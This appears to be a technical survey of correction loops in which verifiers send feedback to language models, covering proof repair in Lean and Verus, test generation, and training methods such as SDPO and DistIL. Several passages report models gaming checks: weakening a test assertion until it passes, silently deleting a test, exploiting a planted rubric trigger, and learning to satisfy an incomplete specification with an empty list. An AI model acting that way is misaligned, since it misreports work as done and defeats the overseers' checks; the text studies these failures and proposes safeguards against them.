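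The tasks differ in how much one correction affects the rest of the answer, which probably matters more. In the dialysis questions, the model can usually correct one action without making another wrong. In graph colouring, a change to one point affects all its neighbours, so a description of one clash gives little information about the solution. Programs fall between the two. The fault in amount_due needs one small change, while a program built on the wrong method may need a complete rewrite, however clearly the message describes the failure.

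The designs also differ. Stechly and colleagues compared feedback with 15 varied attempts, which is a much more demanding test than Hall and Eiers's comparison with retries at temperature 0. However, 100 problems are too few to detect a modest benefit reliably. With success rates around 40%, the study could miss a difference of 10 percentage points between two types of message.

*OProver* offers some evidence from a setting with both repeated attempts and detailed messages. Removing Lean's feedback lowered its larger model's score from 93.3% to 88.4% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. But this also removed all the later rounds, so the model lost its extra attempts as well as the messages. A more useful experiment fixed the total number of attempts and varied how many were revisions of an earlier proof. With at least 16 attempts, chains of 16 rounds worked best on four of the five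 benchmarks. On PutnamBench, the hardest one, chains of 8 rounds worked better, with the remaining attempts used for fresh starts.

Repeated attempts alone don't easily explain that result. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of Lean's messages, because the model saw its failed proof too, and its developers had trained it to make this kind of repair. Still, the messages describe exactly what is missing from a proof, and a model can often supply it without changing the rest.

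I don't think the evidence establishes any one of these reasons, but in practice the task looks like the best guide to whether detailed messages will help. They are most likely to help when the failure has a local fix. When every fix disturbs something else, a sound checker and several fresh attempts may work as well as detailed messages.

### A specification for the message

A feedback message is itself an output that somebody can specify and check. These seven requirements are a reasonable starting point:

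1. **Report the verdict accurately.** "The output violates the specification", "the solver ran out of time" and "the test software crashed" call for different responses. A model that receives "fail" for all of them may rewrite correct code.
2. **Name the violated requirement in the user's words.** A formal clause can follow if the model wrote its output in the same notation.
3. **Give one small counterexample in the output's own terms.** A list of two numbers is easier to follow than a list of 1,681. The sum example needs only three values.
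4. **Replay the counterexample before sending it.** For a program, this can mean running it on the input and confirming the failure. GPT-4's obedience to false criticism shows how much damage a wrong message could do.
5. **Include the actual result, and the expected result if there is only one.** If the specification allows several, the message should say what was wrong with the actual one.
6. **Label guesses.** A failed assertion is a fact, but a suspected line or a suggested direction of change usually isn't.
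7. **Keep it short, and don't hand over the answer.** The full log can stay in a file that the model may open. If the message reveals a test's expected result, the model could write a special case for it, so the final check should include inputs that the model hasn't seen.

For the shipping function, a message that meets these requirements might be:

> The function violates this requirement: "Shipping costs £4 unless the total after any discount is at least £50." For a price of 55 and a discount of 10, it returned 45 instead of the correct 49. The cause may be the condition in line 3, which seems to give free shipping to too many orders.

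## Running the loop and measuring whether it worked

Before the first attempt, whoever sets up a correction loop has to decide what the model may edit, what it sees after a failure, how many rounds it gets, when it should start over, and when the loop should stop and ask a person. What the model may edit matters most, because a model that can edit its own specification can always make its output pass.

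### What the model may edit

In the shipping example, the model could correct line 3 of amount_due, or it could change the expected result in the test from 49 to 45. Either edit would make the test pass. The loop should therefore keep the tests, contract or theorem where the model can't edit them.

Measuring success takes some care in Lean because the theorem and its proof are in the same file. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that starts from a file with one gap where the proof should go. The model rewrites the whole file in every round, including the theorem, so it could change the statement it is supposed to prove. An attempt succeeds only if Lean accepts the file, no proof is missing, and the file satisfies a "proof-hole integrity contract".

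A simple way to enforce such a rule is to save the text before the gap as a fixed prefix and the text after it as a fixed suffix, then reject any file that doesn't begin and end with exactly those. The prefix should include the definitions as well as the theorem. Otherwise, the model could redefine "prime" and prove almost any statement that uses the word.

Another approach is to ignore everything except the proof. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), the system prompts a repair model for a complete corrected theorem but runs the reply as a step inside the original proof. If the model returns a different theorem, Lean rejects the step.

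### Repairs that weaken a test

Protecting the specification is harder when the model's job is to write tests, because its output is then a specification too. Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, give an example in which a Java test adds a connection to a pool and the model has to write the check that follows:

1. The model's first check requires exactly one connection in the pool called "default". It fails because the test uses a different pool name.
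2. After seeing the error, the model requires more than zero connections in "default". This fails too.
3. The model then requires only that the connection manager exists, which passes.

The last check would pass even if adding a connection did nothing. A good repair would have changed the pool's name and kept the number 1.

The example comes from ChatAssert, an existing system that returns test failures to the model and asks for a fix. Li and colleagues compared it with a single prompt on 500 tests from real Java projects. They measured fault detection with mutants, relative to the check that the project's developers had written:

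| | Qwen3-Coder-30B, one prompt | Qwen3-Coder-30B, ChatAssert | GPT-5-mini, one prompt | GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that pass | 55.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |
| Fault detection, failed checks count as 0 | 50.8% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 61.6% |
| Fault detection, where every method passed | 92.8% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 86.3% |

The repair loop detected more faults overall, because a weak check detects more faults than one that doesn't work. But where both methods produced a working check, ChatAssert's was about 5 points weaker. The two systems differ in other ways, so repair may not explain the whole gap. The checks that first passed in later rounds were also weaker, though they may have been for harder problems.

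*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports more blatant cases. One group of tests reached the status "COMPLETED" only because the system silently deleted one of its two tests on the seventh retry. In another, the system replaced `toBe`, which requires an exact value, with `toBeTruthy`, which in JavaScript accepts any non-zero number or non-empty text.

A loop can catch some of this by counting tests and checks before and after each repair, and by rerunning the same mutants. If the repaired test detects fewer mutants than the original did, a person should review it.

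Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, point out that a failed check is ambiguous because the fault may be in the test, the program, the environment or someone's reading of the requirement. They argue that repairing a test's set-up and changing its expected result need different evidence. An error message can justify adding a missing import, but only the requirement can justify changing the expected result from 49 to 45.

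### When the specification is wrong

Some specifications do need to change. If a hidden test demands a function name that the request never mentions, a loop with a fixed specification will keep rejecting good programs. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, has the model repair the specification itself:

1. The model answers a task using a rubric.
2. It criticises its answer using the same rubric.
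3. It receives the task, rubric, answer and criticism, and writes a new rubric.
4. It answers the task again using the new rubric.

Gallego planted a flaw in each rubric. One rubric for film reviews included code that assigned the maximum score to any review containing the word "exorbitant". Across five models with 48 writing tasks each, 59% of the first answers contained the planted word, compared with 3.2% of the final ones. Telling the models not to exploit the rubric still left the word in about 42% of answers. A judge using the original rubric rated the final answers at least as highly as the first ones for every model.

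In a second experiment, the instructions for two coding agents included a false note that a benchmark rewarded ending every text in a particular way, such as with a question. The agents followed the note in 11 of 16 first attempts and none of the 16 final ones.

These flaws were unusually easy to remove because each was a separate passage unrelated to the task, and some were marked as private. The film-review trap included an instruction not to release it, and the prompt in step 3 called for a rubric to use with other models, so a model might have left the trap out without recognising it as a flaw. Gallego acknowledges that real mistakes may be subtler. For example, a specification may be missing a requirement, in which case there is no odd passage to delete.

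The procedure also has no step in which a person approves the new rubric. The model can't reliably tell a planted instruction from a strange but genuine one, such as a company's request that all its messages end with a question. Gallego suggests reusing the revised rubric for similar tasks, which would save time but also spread a bad revision.

The user should approve any change to the specification, as with the original, but the model can draft the change in a separate file while the loop waits. It can include one output that the old version accepts and the new one rejects, or the reverse. If the user approves the change, the verifier should recheck every output that passed under the old version.

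### What the model sees

Deng and colleagues give their repair model the current proof state, the failed step and Lean's error message. Xu and colleagues give theirs the problem, its latest attempt and the latest error, and can add theorems from Lean's mathematical library that might help.

Without the added theorems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 47 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems within 32 rounds. With theorems from the basic version of the paper's search tool, it solved 53 within 8 rounds and 71 within 32, and the 32-round run cost only 9% more. When a loop stalls, new information may help more than 24 additional attempts.

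Xu and colleagues also noticed that the model kept repeating failed proofs. They added a memory that detects a repeated failure and lists the changes that have already led to it. Across 210 problems, this raised the number solved within 8 rounds from 106 to 111, but by round 32 the total was 142 with the memory and 143 without it.

### How much feedback models use

Even very good feedback has limits. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), five models answered questions from nine sets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and long multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer from the answering model, which could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them as it tried again for up to ten rounds.

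With the explanations, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME, the maths competition, which was 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. That is eight more correct answers on a set of 30 questions.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the feedback successfully. Even the best models finished 15–25 points short on AIME and 3–8 points short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

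The GPQA result is surprising because each question has only four options. A model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Instead, the models often repeated the same one or two options.

Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that remained for two versions of Claude 3.7 on four of the sets. It classified between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the set and version, as failures by Claude to use good feedback. People who checked a sample of its labels agreed with 96% of them.

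These labels seem a little harsh in one of the paper's examples. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. The feedback was to look for the cereal that came first, but it included no fact that ruled out wheat, so the model answered wheat again. Wheat is defensible because accounts of the Green Revolution often begin with Norman Borlaug's wheat.

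The researchers tested four possible causes and found little support for any of them:

- **Confidence.** Models that were more confident in their first answers were not consistently harder to correct.
- **Familiarity.** Accuracy didn't follow the popularity of a question's subject, measured by Wikipedia page views.
- **Complexity.** Problems with more reasoning steps didn't produce noticeably more resistance.
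- **The questions themselves.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

These tests mostly measured correlations, and some used only one or two models, so they don't rule out every version of these explanations. The cause is still unknown, and newer models may behave differently.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reached a more encouraging result in September 2026. They collected 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations with chatbots, leaving out personal preferences such as a late request for a vegan recipe. Two models revised the original responses, once with the feedback and once without it, and a stronger model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. The researchers also ran the test on 2,000 responses with planted errors:

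| | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

Gemini resolved 70% of the real complaints when the prompt simply told it to improve the response (first column), so the feedback accounts for 19 of the 89 percentage points in the second column.

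The figures for real complaints are also rough. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge may also have favoured models that were given the feedback, since it checked whether revisions addressed that feedback. The results for planted errors are better evidence and show the same pattern.

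The two studies are compatible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the gain from one revision, while Jiang and colleagues focused on the errors that remained after up to ten. Feedback can resolve many problems but leave some that no explanation seems to fix.

A loop can also discard a good correction by using the wrong judge. In 215 of the real cases, the first judge marked only Gemini's revision with feedback as resolving the complaint. A judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint picked that revision only 34% of the time. Some of the first judge's labels are probably wrong, but this is still a good reason to show the judge the requirement instead of asking which response is better.

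### How many rounds, and what to do next

The right number of rounds depends on what the model is repairing. Deng and colleagues allowed up to three repairs of each failed proof step, and the first repair provided 84–96% of the total gain. In Xu and colleagues' algebra test, where the model repaired whole proofs, the number of problems solved with the search tool rose from 53 after 8 rounds to 69 after 16, but only to 71 after 32. A team can set its own limit by recording the round in which each answer first passes and stopping where few new passes appear.

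Resampling makes sense when a repair produces the same error again, or when every repair breaks something else, as in the graph-colouring study. The new attempt needs to differ from the failed ones. Jiang and colleagues found that raising the temperature a little each round barely helped. It worked better to generate 25 answers and discard any that had already failed, although accuracy still fell short of the target.

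The loop should hand some failures to a person. If fresh attempts with different methods all fail on the same clause, the clause may be impossible to satisfy or too strict. If two requirements conflict, a person should choose between them, not the model. The loop should also stop when the verifier no longer returns a real verdict. In the last phase of *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, 113 of 114 reports contained no runnable test, so more rounds of the same kind would have been pointless.

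When the loop stops, the user should receive the best attempt, clearly marked as rejected, along with the requirement that it still fails.

### Repair and resampling on an equal budget

Whether repair is worthwhile depends on what else the system could have done with the same time. Deng and colleagues' October 2026 study provides enough detail to make that comparison. Their prover builds a Lean proof one step at a time. At each point, a small model proposes K possible steps, and a second model may repair each rejected step up to R times. When R = 0, the system samples steps without repairing any.

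They tested every combination on the same 1,990 theorems. These are the results with no repairs and with one:

| K | R | Average time per theorem | Theorems solved | Newly solved with repair | Lost with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29.7 s | 7.1% | | |
| 1 | 1 | 30.3 s | 9.0% | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 54.9 s | 20.9% | | |
| 3 | 1 | 83.9 s | 23.8% | 57 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 116.0 s | 29.9% | | |
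| 5 | 1 | 191.6 s | 33.5% | 72 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 200.5 s | 34.8% | | |
| 8 | 1 | 367.3 s | 38.7% | 83 | 6 |

The system solved more theorems with repair at every value of K, but repair also took time that could have been used to draw more samples. With K = 5, adding one repair solved 71 more theorems and added 75.6 seconds per theorem. Raising K from 5 to 8 without repair solved about 98 more and took slightly more time, adding 84.5 seconds per theorem.

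Extra samples were also the better use of time at K = 3. Repair was clearly the better use of time only at K = 1, where it gained 38 theorems at less than a second each.

Deng and colleagues object to comparing average times, because theorems that run until the ten-minute limit inflate the averages. They instead give each theorem the same time limit with and without repair. At K = 8, one repair added 0.6 percentage points with a 100-second limit and 2.8 points with a 600-second limit. When the limit was about 50 seconds, repair could delay a proof past it.

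The reported gains compare systems with the same K, which is a fair test of adding repair to a given sampler. They show that repair finds proofs the same sampler misses, but not that repair is the best use of the time, because a larger K might have done better. The researchers didn't test any K above 8, which would be the natural comparison for K = 8 with repair.

It also doesn't isolate the value of Lean's error messages, because the repair model is much larger than the model that proposes the steps, at 4 billion parameters, and has special training in fixing proofs. Having the larger model propose fresh steps without seeing the errors would help separate the effect of the messages from the effect of using a different model.

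The results by error type are useful for deciding what to repair. With K = 8 and one repair, the system turned 6.2% of 89,634 rejected steps into valid ones. The rate was 14.6% for steps that made no progress and 1.8% for type mismatches, even though Lean's message for a type mismatch is quite precise. Deng and colleagues suggest that type mismatches usually need a different proof strategy. These percentages count individual steps, most of which didn't lead to a newly solved theorem.

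A smaller test on competition-style problems gave similar results. On 89 held-out theorems, one repair raised the number solved from 17 to 27, and a second raised it to 28, with none lost. The test did not compare repair with extra sampling.

### What to report

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the experimental conditions. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair*, examined ten experimental set-ups from seven studies. In five, the researchers told the system where the bug was. Six didn't make clear which project files the system could read, and four didn't state a common limit on time, attempts or cost. The sample is small and deliberately varied, so it doesn't show how common these omissions are, but it does show that two scores on the same benchmark can measure performance on different tasks.

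Repair and resampling should be compared under the same limit on time or money. Giving them equal numbers of attempts can be misleading because a repair attempt often has a longer prompt and may use a larger model.

At K = 8, the system solved a net 77 more theorems, after subtracting 6 that it no longer solved in time. In other loops, a revision can make a right answer wrong, so the accuracy formula needs the rate at which this happens as well as the rate at which wrong answers are corrected. Jiang and colleagues' experiment can't measure the first rate, because it used the reference answers to select only wrong answers for retrying.

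The final tests should include some hidden checks, which the loop never uses for feedback. If a team looks at the results of these checks and then gives the model another round, the checks are no longer hidden.

Jiang and colleagues hid the final answers from the feedback, and in the multiplication tasks they also hid the partial products. Revealing those products would have left the model only a simple addition. Anyone who reports a gain from feedback should describe what the messages contained and what the system removed from them.

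For the Lean study, the main conditions fit in a short table:

| What to report | Deng and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|
| What the model could change | One proof step at a time |
| What it saw after a failure | The proof state, the failed step and Lean's error message |
| How it knew where to make the repair | Lean had rejected a particular step |
| Limits | Up to three repairs of each step, and 600 seconds per theorem on one graphics processor |
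| Final check | Lean, which also supplied the feedback |

Using the same checker for feedback and the final result is reasonable here, because a valid proof covers everything the theorem states.

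## Training a model to use feedback

The repair model in Deng and colleagues' prover was trained specifically to fix proofs. Without such training, a small model may barely benefit from a verifier's message. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, broken Lean proofs with Lean's error messages, and it repaired 1.1% of them. Larger models do much better, but Jiang and colleagues found that even they can fail to use good feedback. Feedback in a prompt also has no lasting effect on the model, so it may make the same mistake for the next user.

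Training can make a model better at repairing an answer after receiving feedback, or better at avoiding the mistake in the first place, but improving one skill doesn't guarantee improvement in the other. Training also requires access to the model's weights and many examples or attempts, so prompting is the sensible first choice if the model already repairs most of its failures.

### Learning from broken proofs

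The most direct method is supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct repairs. Public collections contain almost no failed proofs, so Wang and colleagues made their own from 39,492 correct ones. Their dataset, APRIL, has 260,125 examples, which they produced as follows:

1. Damage a correct proof in one of four ways: replace a theorem it uses with a similar one, swap up to three proof commands for related ones, have a language model fill in a hidden line, or have it rewrite the end of the proof.
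2. Run Lean and keep the damaged proof only if it fails.
3. Record the error message, the line where it occurred and what remained to be proved there.
4. Have a language model explain the error and suggest a fix.

The model being trained receives the broken proof and Lean's feedback. It learns to write the explanation, the suggested fix and the original proof, in that order. The test used 1,835 broken proofs of theorems that were not in the training set, with one attempt at each:

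| Model | Before training | Trained to explain and repair | Trained only to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 11.1% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5% | 34.6% | 36.7% |

Learning to explain didn't help repair. It cost each model between 2 and 5 percentage points.

The explanations did help a different model, DeepSeek, which repaired 4% of the proofs with explanations from the untrained Qwen3-4B and 29% with explanations from the trained one. If those explanations included the suggested fix, which often names the right theorem or command, some of them nearly gave DeepSeek the repair.

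Qwen3-4B's 27.4% is slightly higher than the 26.8% that the much larger Goedel-Prover-V2-32B scored without this training. However, the result depends on the kind of damage:

| Damage | Share of test | Qwen3-4B, trained | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, not trained on APRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped commands | 22% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Replaced theorem | 60% | 26.8% | 23.0% |
| One line written by a model | 11% | 16.0% | 28.5% |
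| Ending written by a model | 8% | 13.2% | 32.6% |

The small model did better only on the artificial swaps, which make up most of the test. It may have learned to undo those particular swaps. Training Goedel-Prover-V2-8B had a similar effect. Its success rate rose from 12.7% to 36.8% on replaced theorems but fell from 20.0% to 18.5% on single lines written by a model. A correction loop mostly has to fix a language model's mistakes, so APRIL's overall figures probably overstate how much this training would help such a loop.

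### Rewarding repairs that pass

In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own repairs, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) uses this method to build TopoVerus, which repairs proofs in Verus. TopoVerus trains the model to write counterexamples itself, whereas ExVerus relied on a solver for them. Each response contains a counterexample, a rationale for the repair and the repaired program.

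One of the test programs finds the largest profit from buying on one day and selling on a later day. Its faulty invariant required the best profit so far to be at least as large as the profit from any pair of days in the whole list. The model's counterexample was the price list [5, 3, 7] before the loop starts, when the best profit is still 0. Buying at 5 and selling at 7 gives a profit of 2, so the invariant is false. Limiting the invariant to the days the loop has already visited fixes it.

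Training began with 461 worked repairs, whose reasoning came from a stronger model that could see a verified proof. After that, the model wrote eight responses to each problem, and a method called GRPO compared each response's reward with the group's average. The reward was:

R = S × [G × (P + a·D) + b·F]

- S is 0 if the response changes the executable program or the specification, and 1 otherwise.
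- P is 1 if Verus accepts the repaired program, and 0 otherwise.
- D measures how many invariants from a known proof appear in the response, and whether each comes after the ones it depends on.
- F rewards the required format, and G reduces the reward if parts of the explanation are missing.
- a and b are fixed weights.

The formula multiplies everything else by S, so a repair that weakens the postcondition gets no reward, even if Verus accepts it. The formula doesn't check whether a counterexample is true. The model gets credit for a counterexample only when the repair that follows it does well.

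To calculate D, the researchers used Verus to test which sets of invariants could be proved together. An invariant depends on another if every provable set that contains the first also contains the second. In a binary search, for example, the model should establish that the two position markers stay within the list before it writes invariants about the values on either side of them.

Sun and colleagues tested four versions of their model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 471 problems. Each run allowed up to ten rounds of feedback from Verus:

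| Version | Problems solved in one run |
|---|---|
| Worked repairs with ordinary explanations | 39.3% |
| Worked repairs with counterexamples | 50.5% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning without D | 53.7% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning with D | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for comparison | 55.9% |

Learning to write counterexamples added 11.2 points before any reinforcement learning. The verifier's verdict then added 3.2 points, and rewarding the order of the invariants added another 7.9. Each version had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

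More rounds of feedback also reduced the benefit of D. On a smaller set of 63 problems, D led to four extra solutions after two rounds but only one after 32.

TopoVerus's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on the mix of problems. More than half come from ObfsBench, which disguises variable names. TopoVerus solved 69.9% of these, and Claude solved 62.0%. On 53 problems from real systems software, TopoVerus solved 30.2% and Claude solved 75.5%. The appendix refers to ObfsBench as "Obfuscated-VerusBench", and some of the training programs seem to come from VerusBench. Sun and colleagues say the training and test programs don't overlap, but it isn't clear whether this excludes disguised versions of the same program.

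Other models also received TopoVerus's counterexamples, along with 118 failed proofs. The 64.3% improvement reported in the abstract is DeepSeek's relative increase from 11.9% to 19.5% of the proofs repaired, or nine more repairs. The version trained without D produced the same gain for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.5 benefited more from the full version, which raised its repair rate from 31.4% to 39.0%.

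### Learning from the message itself

A pass-or-fail reward discards everything else in the verifier's message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, a method that uses the message in training. The same model acts as a student, which sees only the question, and as a teacher, which also has the feedback in its prompt.

1. The student answers the question x with y.
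2. A verifier or another source provides feedback f.
3. The teacher reads x and f and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of y. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The objective is to minimise this sum over every position t in the answer:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

The first π_θ gives the student's probabilities for the next token, and the second gives the teacher's. KL measures how much they differ. Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each step so that the teacher doesn't learn to ignore the feedback.

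In the paper's example, the request is for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student writes "list(range(1, n + 1))", and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's range stops before its second number, so the only mistake is the "+ 1". These invented probabilities show what the teacher's signal might look like:

| Token | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
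| "range", earlier in the line | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| "+" after n | 90% | 20% | −1.50 |
| ")" after n | 8% | 75% | +2.24 |

Training makes "+" less likely here and ")" more likely, without changing the probability of "range". GRPO would instead give every token in an answer the same signal. If one answer in a group of four passes, the average reward is 0.25, so every token of a failed answer gets −0.25, including the correct ones. If all four fail, every token gets 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

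The example also shows that feedback can add a requirement for one person that doesn't apply to everyone. The original request didn't exclude n, and most people would expect "from 1 to n" to include it, so a student trained on this feedback may start leaving out n for users who want it.

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. The paper also compares the 48.8% with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5%, but this comparison is unfair because the SDPO model appears to have been trained on the same 131 problems, with feedback from half of the tests later used to mark its answers. The comparison with GRPO is more reliable because both methods had this advantage.

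SDPO depends on how well the model can already use feedback. It helped larger models more, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The paper's claim of a threefold saving at test time comes from a different experiment. Here SDPO trained on one hard question at a time, updating the model after every 16 attempts. On nine very hard questions, it needed about a third as many attempts as the alternatives to reach a 22% chance of finding a solution. After 2,750 attempts, the chances were:

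| Method | Nine very hard questions | Nineteen hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |
| Fresh attempts | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Repeated prompting with feedback | 35.6% | 68.4% |

Adding feedback to the prompt did worse than starting afresh, possibly because the prompt filled up and the system had to discard older messages. SDPO avoids that limit by storing what it learns in the model's weights. It needed fewer attempts, but each update takes extra computation, and nine questions are too few to establish how large the reduction in attempts would usually be.

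### Objections to SDPO

Three other papers from February to June 2026 propose different ways to learn from text feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from the premise that most users want a good first answer, not a discussion. They found that rewarding a model for both its first answer and its revision often did little to improve the first answer. On a set of logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, a model trained on first answers alone scored 37.3%, and one trained on both scored 35.2%. One of their three kinds of puzzle was a clear exception, where training on both raised the score from 12.5% to 95.0%.

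The paper proposes two remedies. One trains the model to give its revised answer immediately, as if it had never seen the critique, and the other trains it to predict the critique. These raised the score on the logic puzzles to 80.2% and 88.0% respectively, but the gains on competition maths were much smaller. The critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the model being trained had 8 billion, so a team without such a strong critic might gain less.

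Song and colleagues criticise SDPO because its objective doesn't include the reward. Their remedy based on revised answers takes each revision's reward and subtracts the average reward of the first answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that one of four first answers is right and all four revisions are. Each revision then gets a signal of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing.

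In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) object that SDPO doesn't train its teacher to interpret feedback, so the teacher's help levels off as the student improves. Their method, VPD, alternates between training the teacher to tell successful attempts from failed ones and training the student to match the teacher. They sometimes describe SDPO's teacher as fixed, which is a little unfair because it shares the student's weights and improves during training, though only as a side effect. They also acknowledge that ordinary reward-based training still works best for hard maths and for models with no instruction training.

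The most fundamental objection comes from Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. They prove that moving towards a better teacher in the way SDPO does can make the student worse. Here is an example with three possible answers and invented probabilities:

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a small SDPO-style step |
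|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 40% | 12.4% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 5% | 42.9% |
| Bad | 0 | 40% | 55% | 44.6% |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.339 |

The step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher ÷ student)^0.1 and rescales them to add up to 100%. The teacher gives the mediocre answer a very low probability, so the step lowers the student's probability for that answer, and much of the difference goes to the bad one. A simple mixture of 90% student and 10% teacher would raise the average reward to 0.3575. Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, approximates this kind of mixture step.

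A second objection to SDPO is that it scores each token only by the disagreement at that token. If a program starts with the wrong method, the disagreement may not appear until much later, and SDPO won't attribute it to the tokens that introduced the method. DistIL adds a term that attributes later disagreement to earlier tokens.

These proofs show that SDPO can fail, but they don't establish how often it does. In practice, DistIL's lead is modest, at 48.2% to 46.7% on LiveCodeBench and 76.1% to 73.0% on science questions with the same model. Agrawal and colleagues don't compare DistIL with VPD or with Song and colleagues' methods, so there is no good basis for choosing among them.

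### When the feedback contains the answer

In a correction loop, a model can copy the answer if the feedback message contains it. During training, the student must produce the answer without seeing the message, so including the answer can be useful as long as the final test uses new questions.

Hübotter and colleagues tested whether error messages still help when training also uses a correct solution, which they took from the student's other attempts. Training with only the output from the programming tests scored 39.9%, and training with only a correct solution scored 42.6%. Using both scored 48.3%, so the error messages still helped.

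Agrawal and colleagues used reference solutions to 738 maths problems that a model had failed 512 times each. Training with GRPO taught the model nothing on these problems because every attempt failed. Training a model to copy the solutions lowered its scores on most of the separate test sets. DistIL used the same solutions as feedback on the model's own attempts, which improved most scores. How a method uses the solutions seems to matter more than whether it has them.

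However, a higher score doesn't mean that the reasoning is better. SDPO's answers to science questions were on average more than three times shorter than GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues present as more efficient reasoning. In their example, the task is to choose the value of a molecule's chemical property from 1.32, 1.85, 2.61 and 3.76. SDPO's answer asserts that such values typically fall between 2 and 3 and picks 2.61, the only option in that range. The answer is correct but looks more like a good guess than a calculation. A teacher that has seen the solution might encourage such guesses, since it can favour the right answer even when the preceding steps don't support it. One example can't establish that, and the researchers didn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

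### When the specification is incomplete

None of these experiments directly tests what a model learns from an incomplete specification. The reward formula suggests what would happen. Suppose GRPO compares four programs using the earlier sorting specification, which requires only that the output be in increasing order:

| Program | Signal with the incomplete specification | Signal if the output must also keep every item |
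|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Always returns an empty list | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Leaves two items out of order | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Returns the list unchanged | −0.5 | −0.25 |

With the incomplete specification, training encourages a program that returns the empty list as much as it encourages the correct program. If the empty-list program is easier to produce, the model may learn to produce it regularly, whereas in a correction loop it would be a single bad answer.

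More detailed messages from the verifier won't fix this, but a user can point out that the items are missing, and training on that complaint could help.

TopoVerus's safety rule stops the model from weakening the specification, but a specification that was weak from the start earns the same reward as a complete one. This does limited damage because the model can't change the program, but a model that also writes the program has much more room to exploit a gap in the specification.

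APRIL's test for success requires only that the repaired proof compile. The paper's description of the test doesn't mention a check for missing proofs marked "sorry" or for changes to the theorem. Supervised training is unlikely to teach the model these shortcuts, since all its examples are real repairs, but the same test would be a poor reward for reinforcement learning.

SDPO's programming experiment offers some indirect evidence on whether the model overfits to the tests used for feedback. The feedback came from half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them. The score rose by about 21 points, so the model did more than exploit gaps in the feedback tests. But the main results don't include how many programs passed those tests and failed the rest, which would show overfitting more directly.

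A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a complete specification and one with some clauses removed, and then score both against the complete specification. A team training a model can do something similar by leaving some requirements out of both the reward and the feedback. If the pass rate on the rewarded requirements keeps rising while the pass rate on the others falls, the model is probably learning to exploit the specification.
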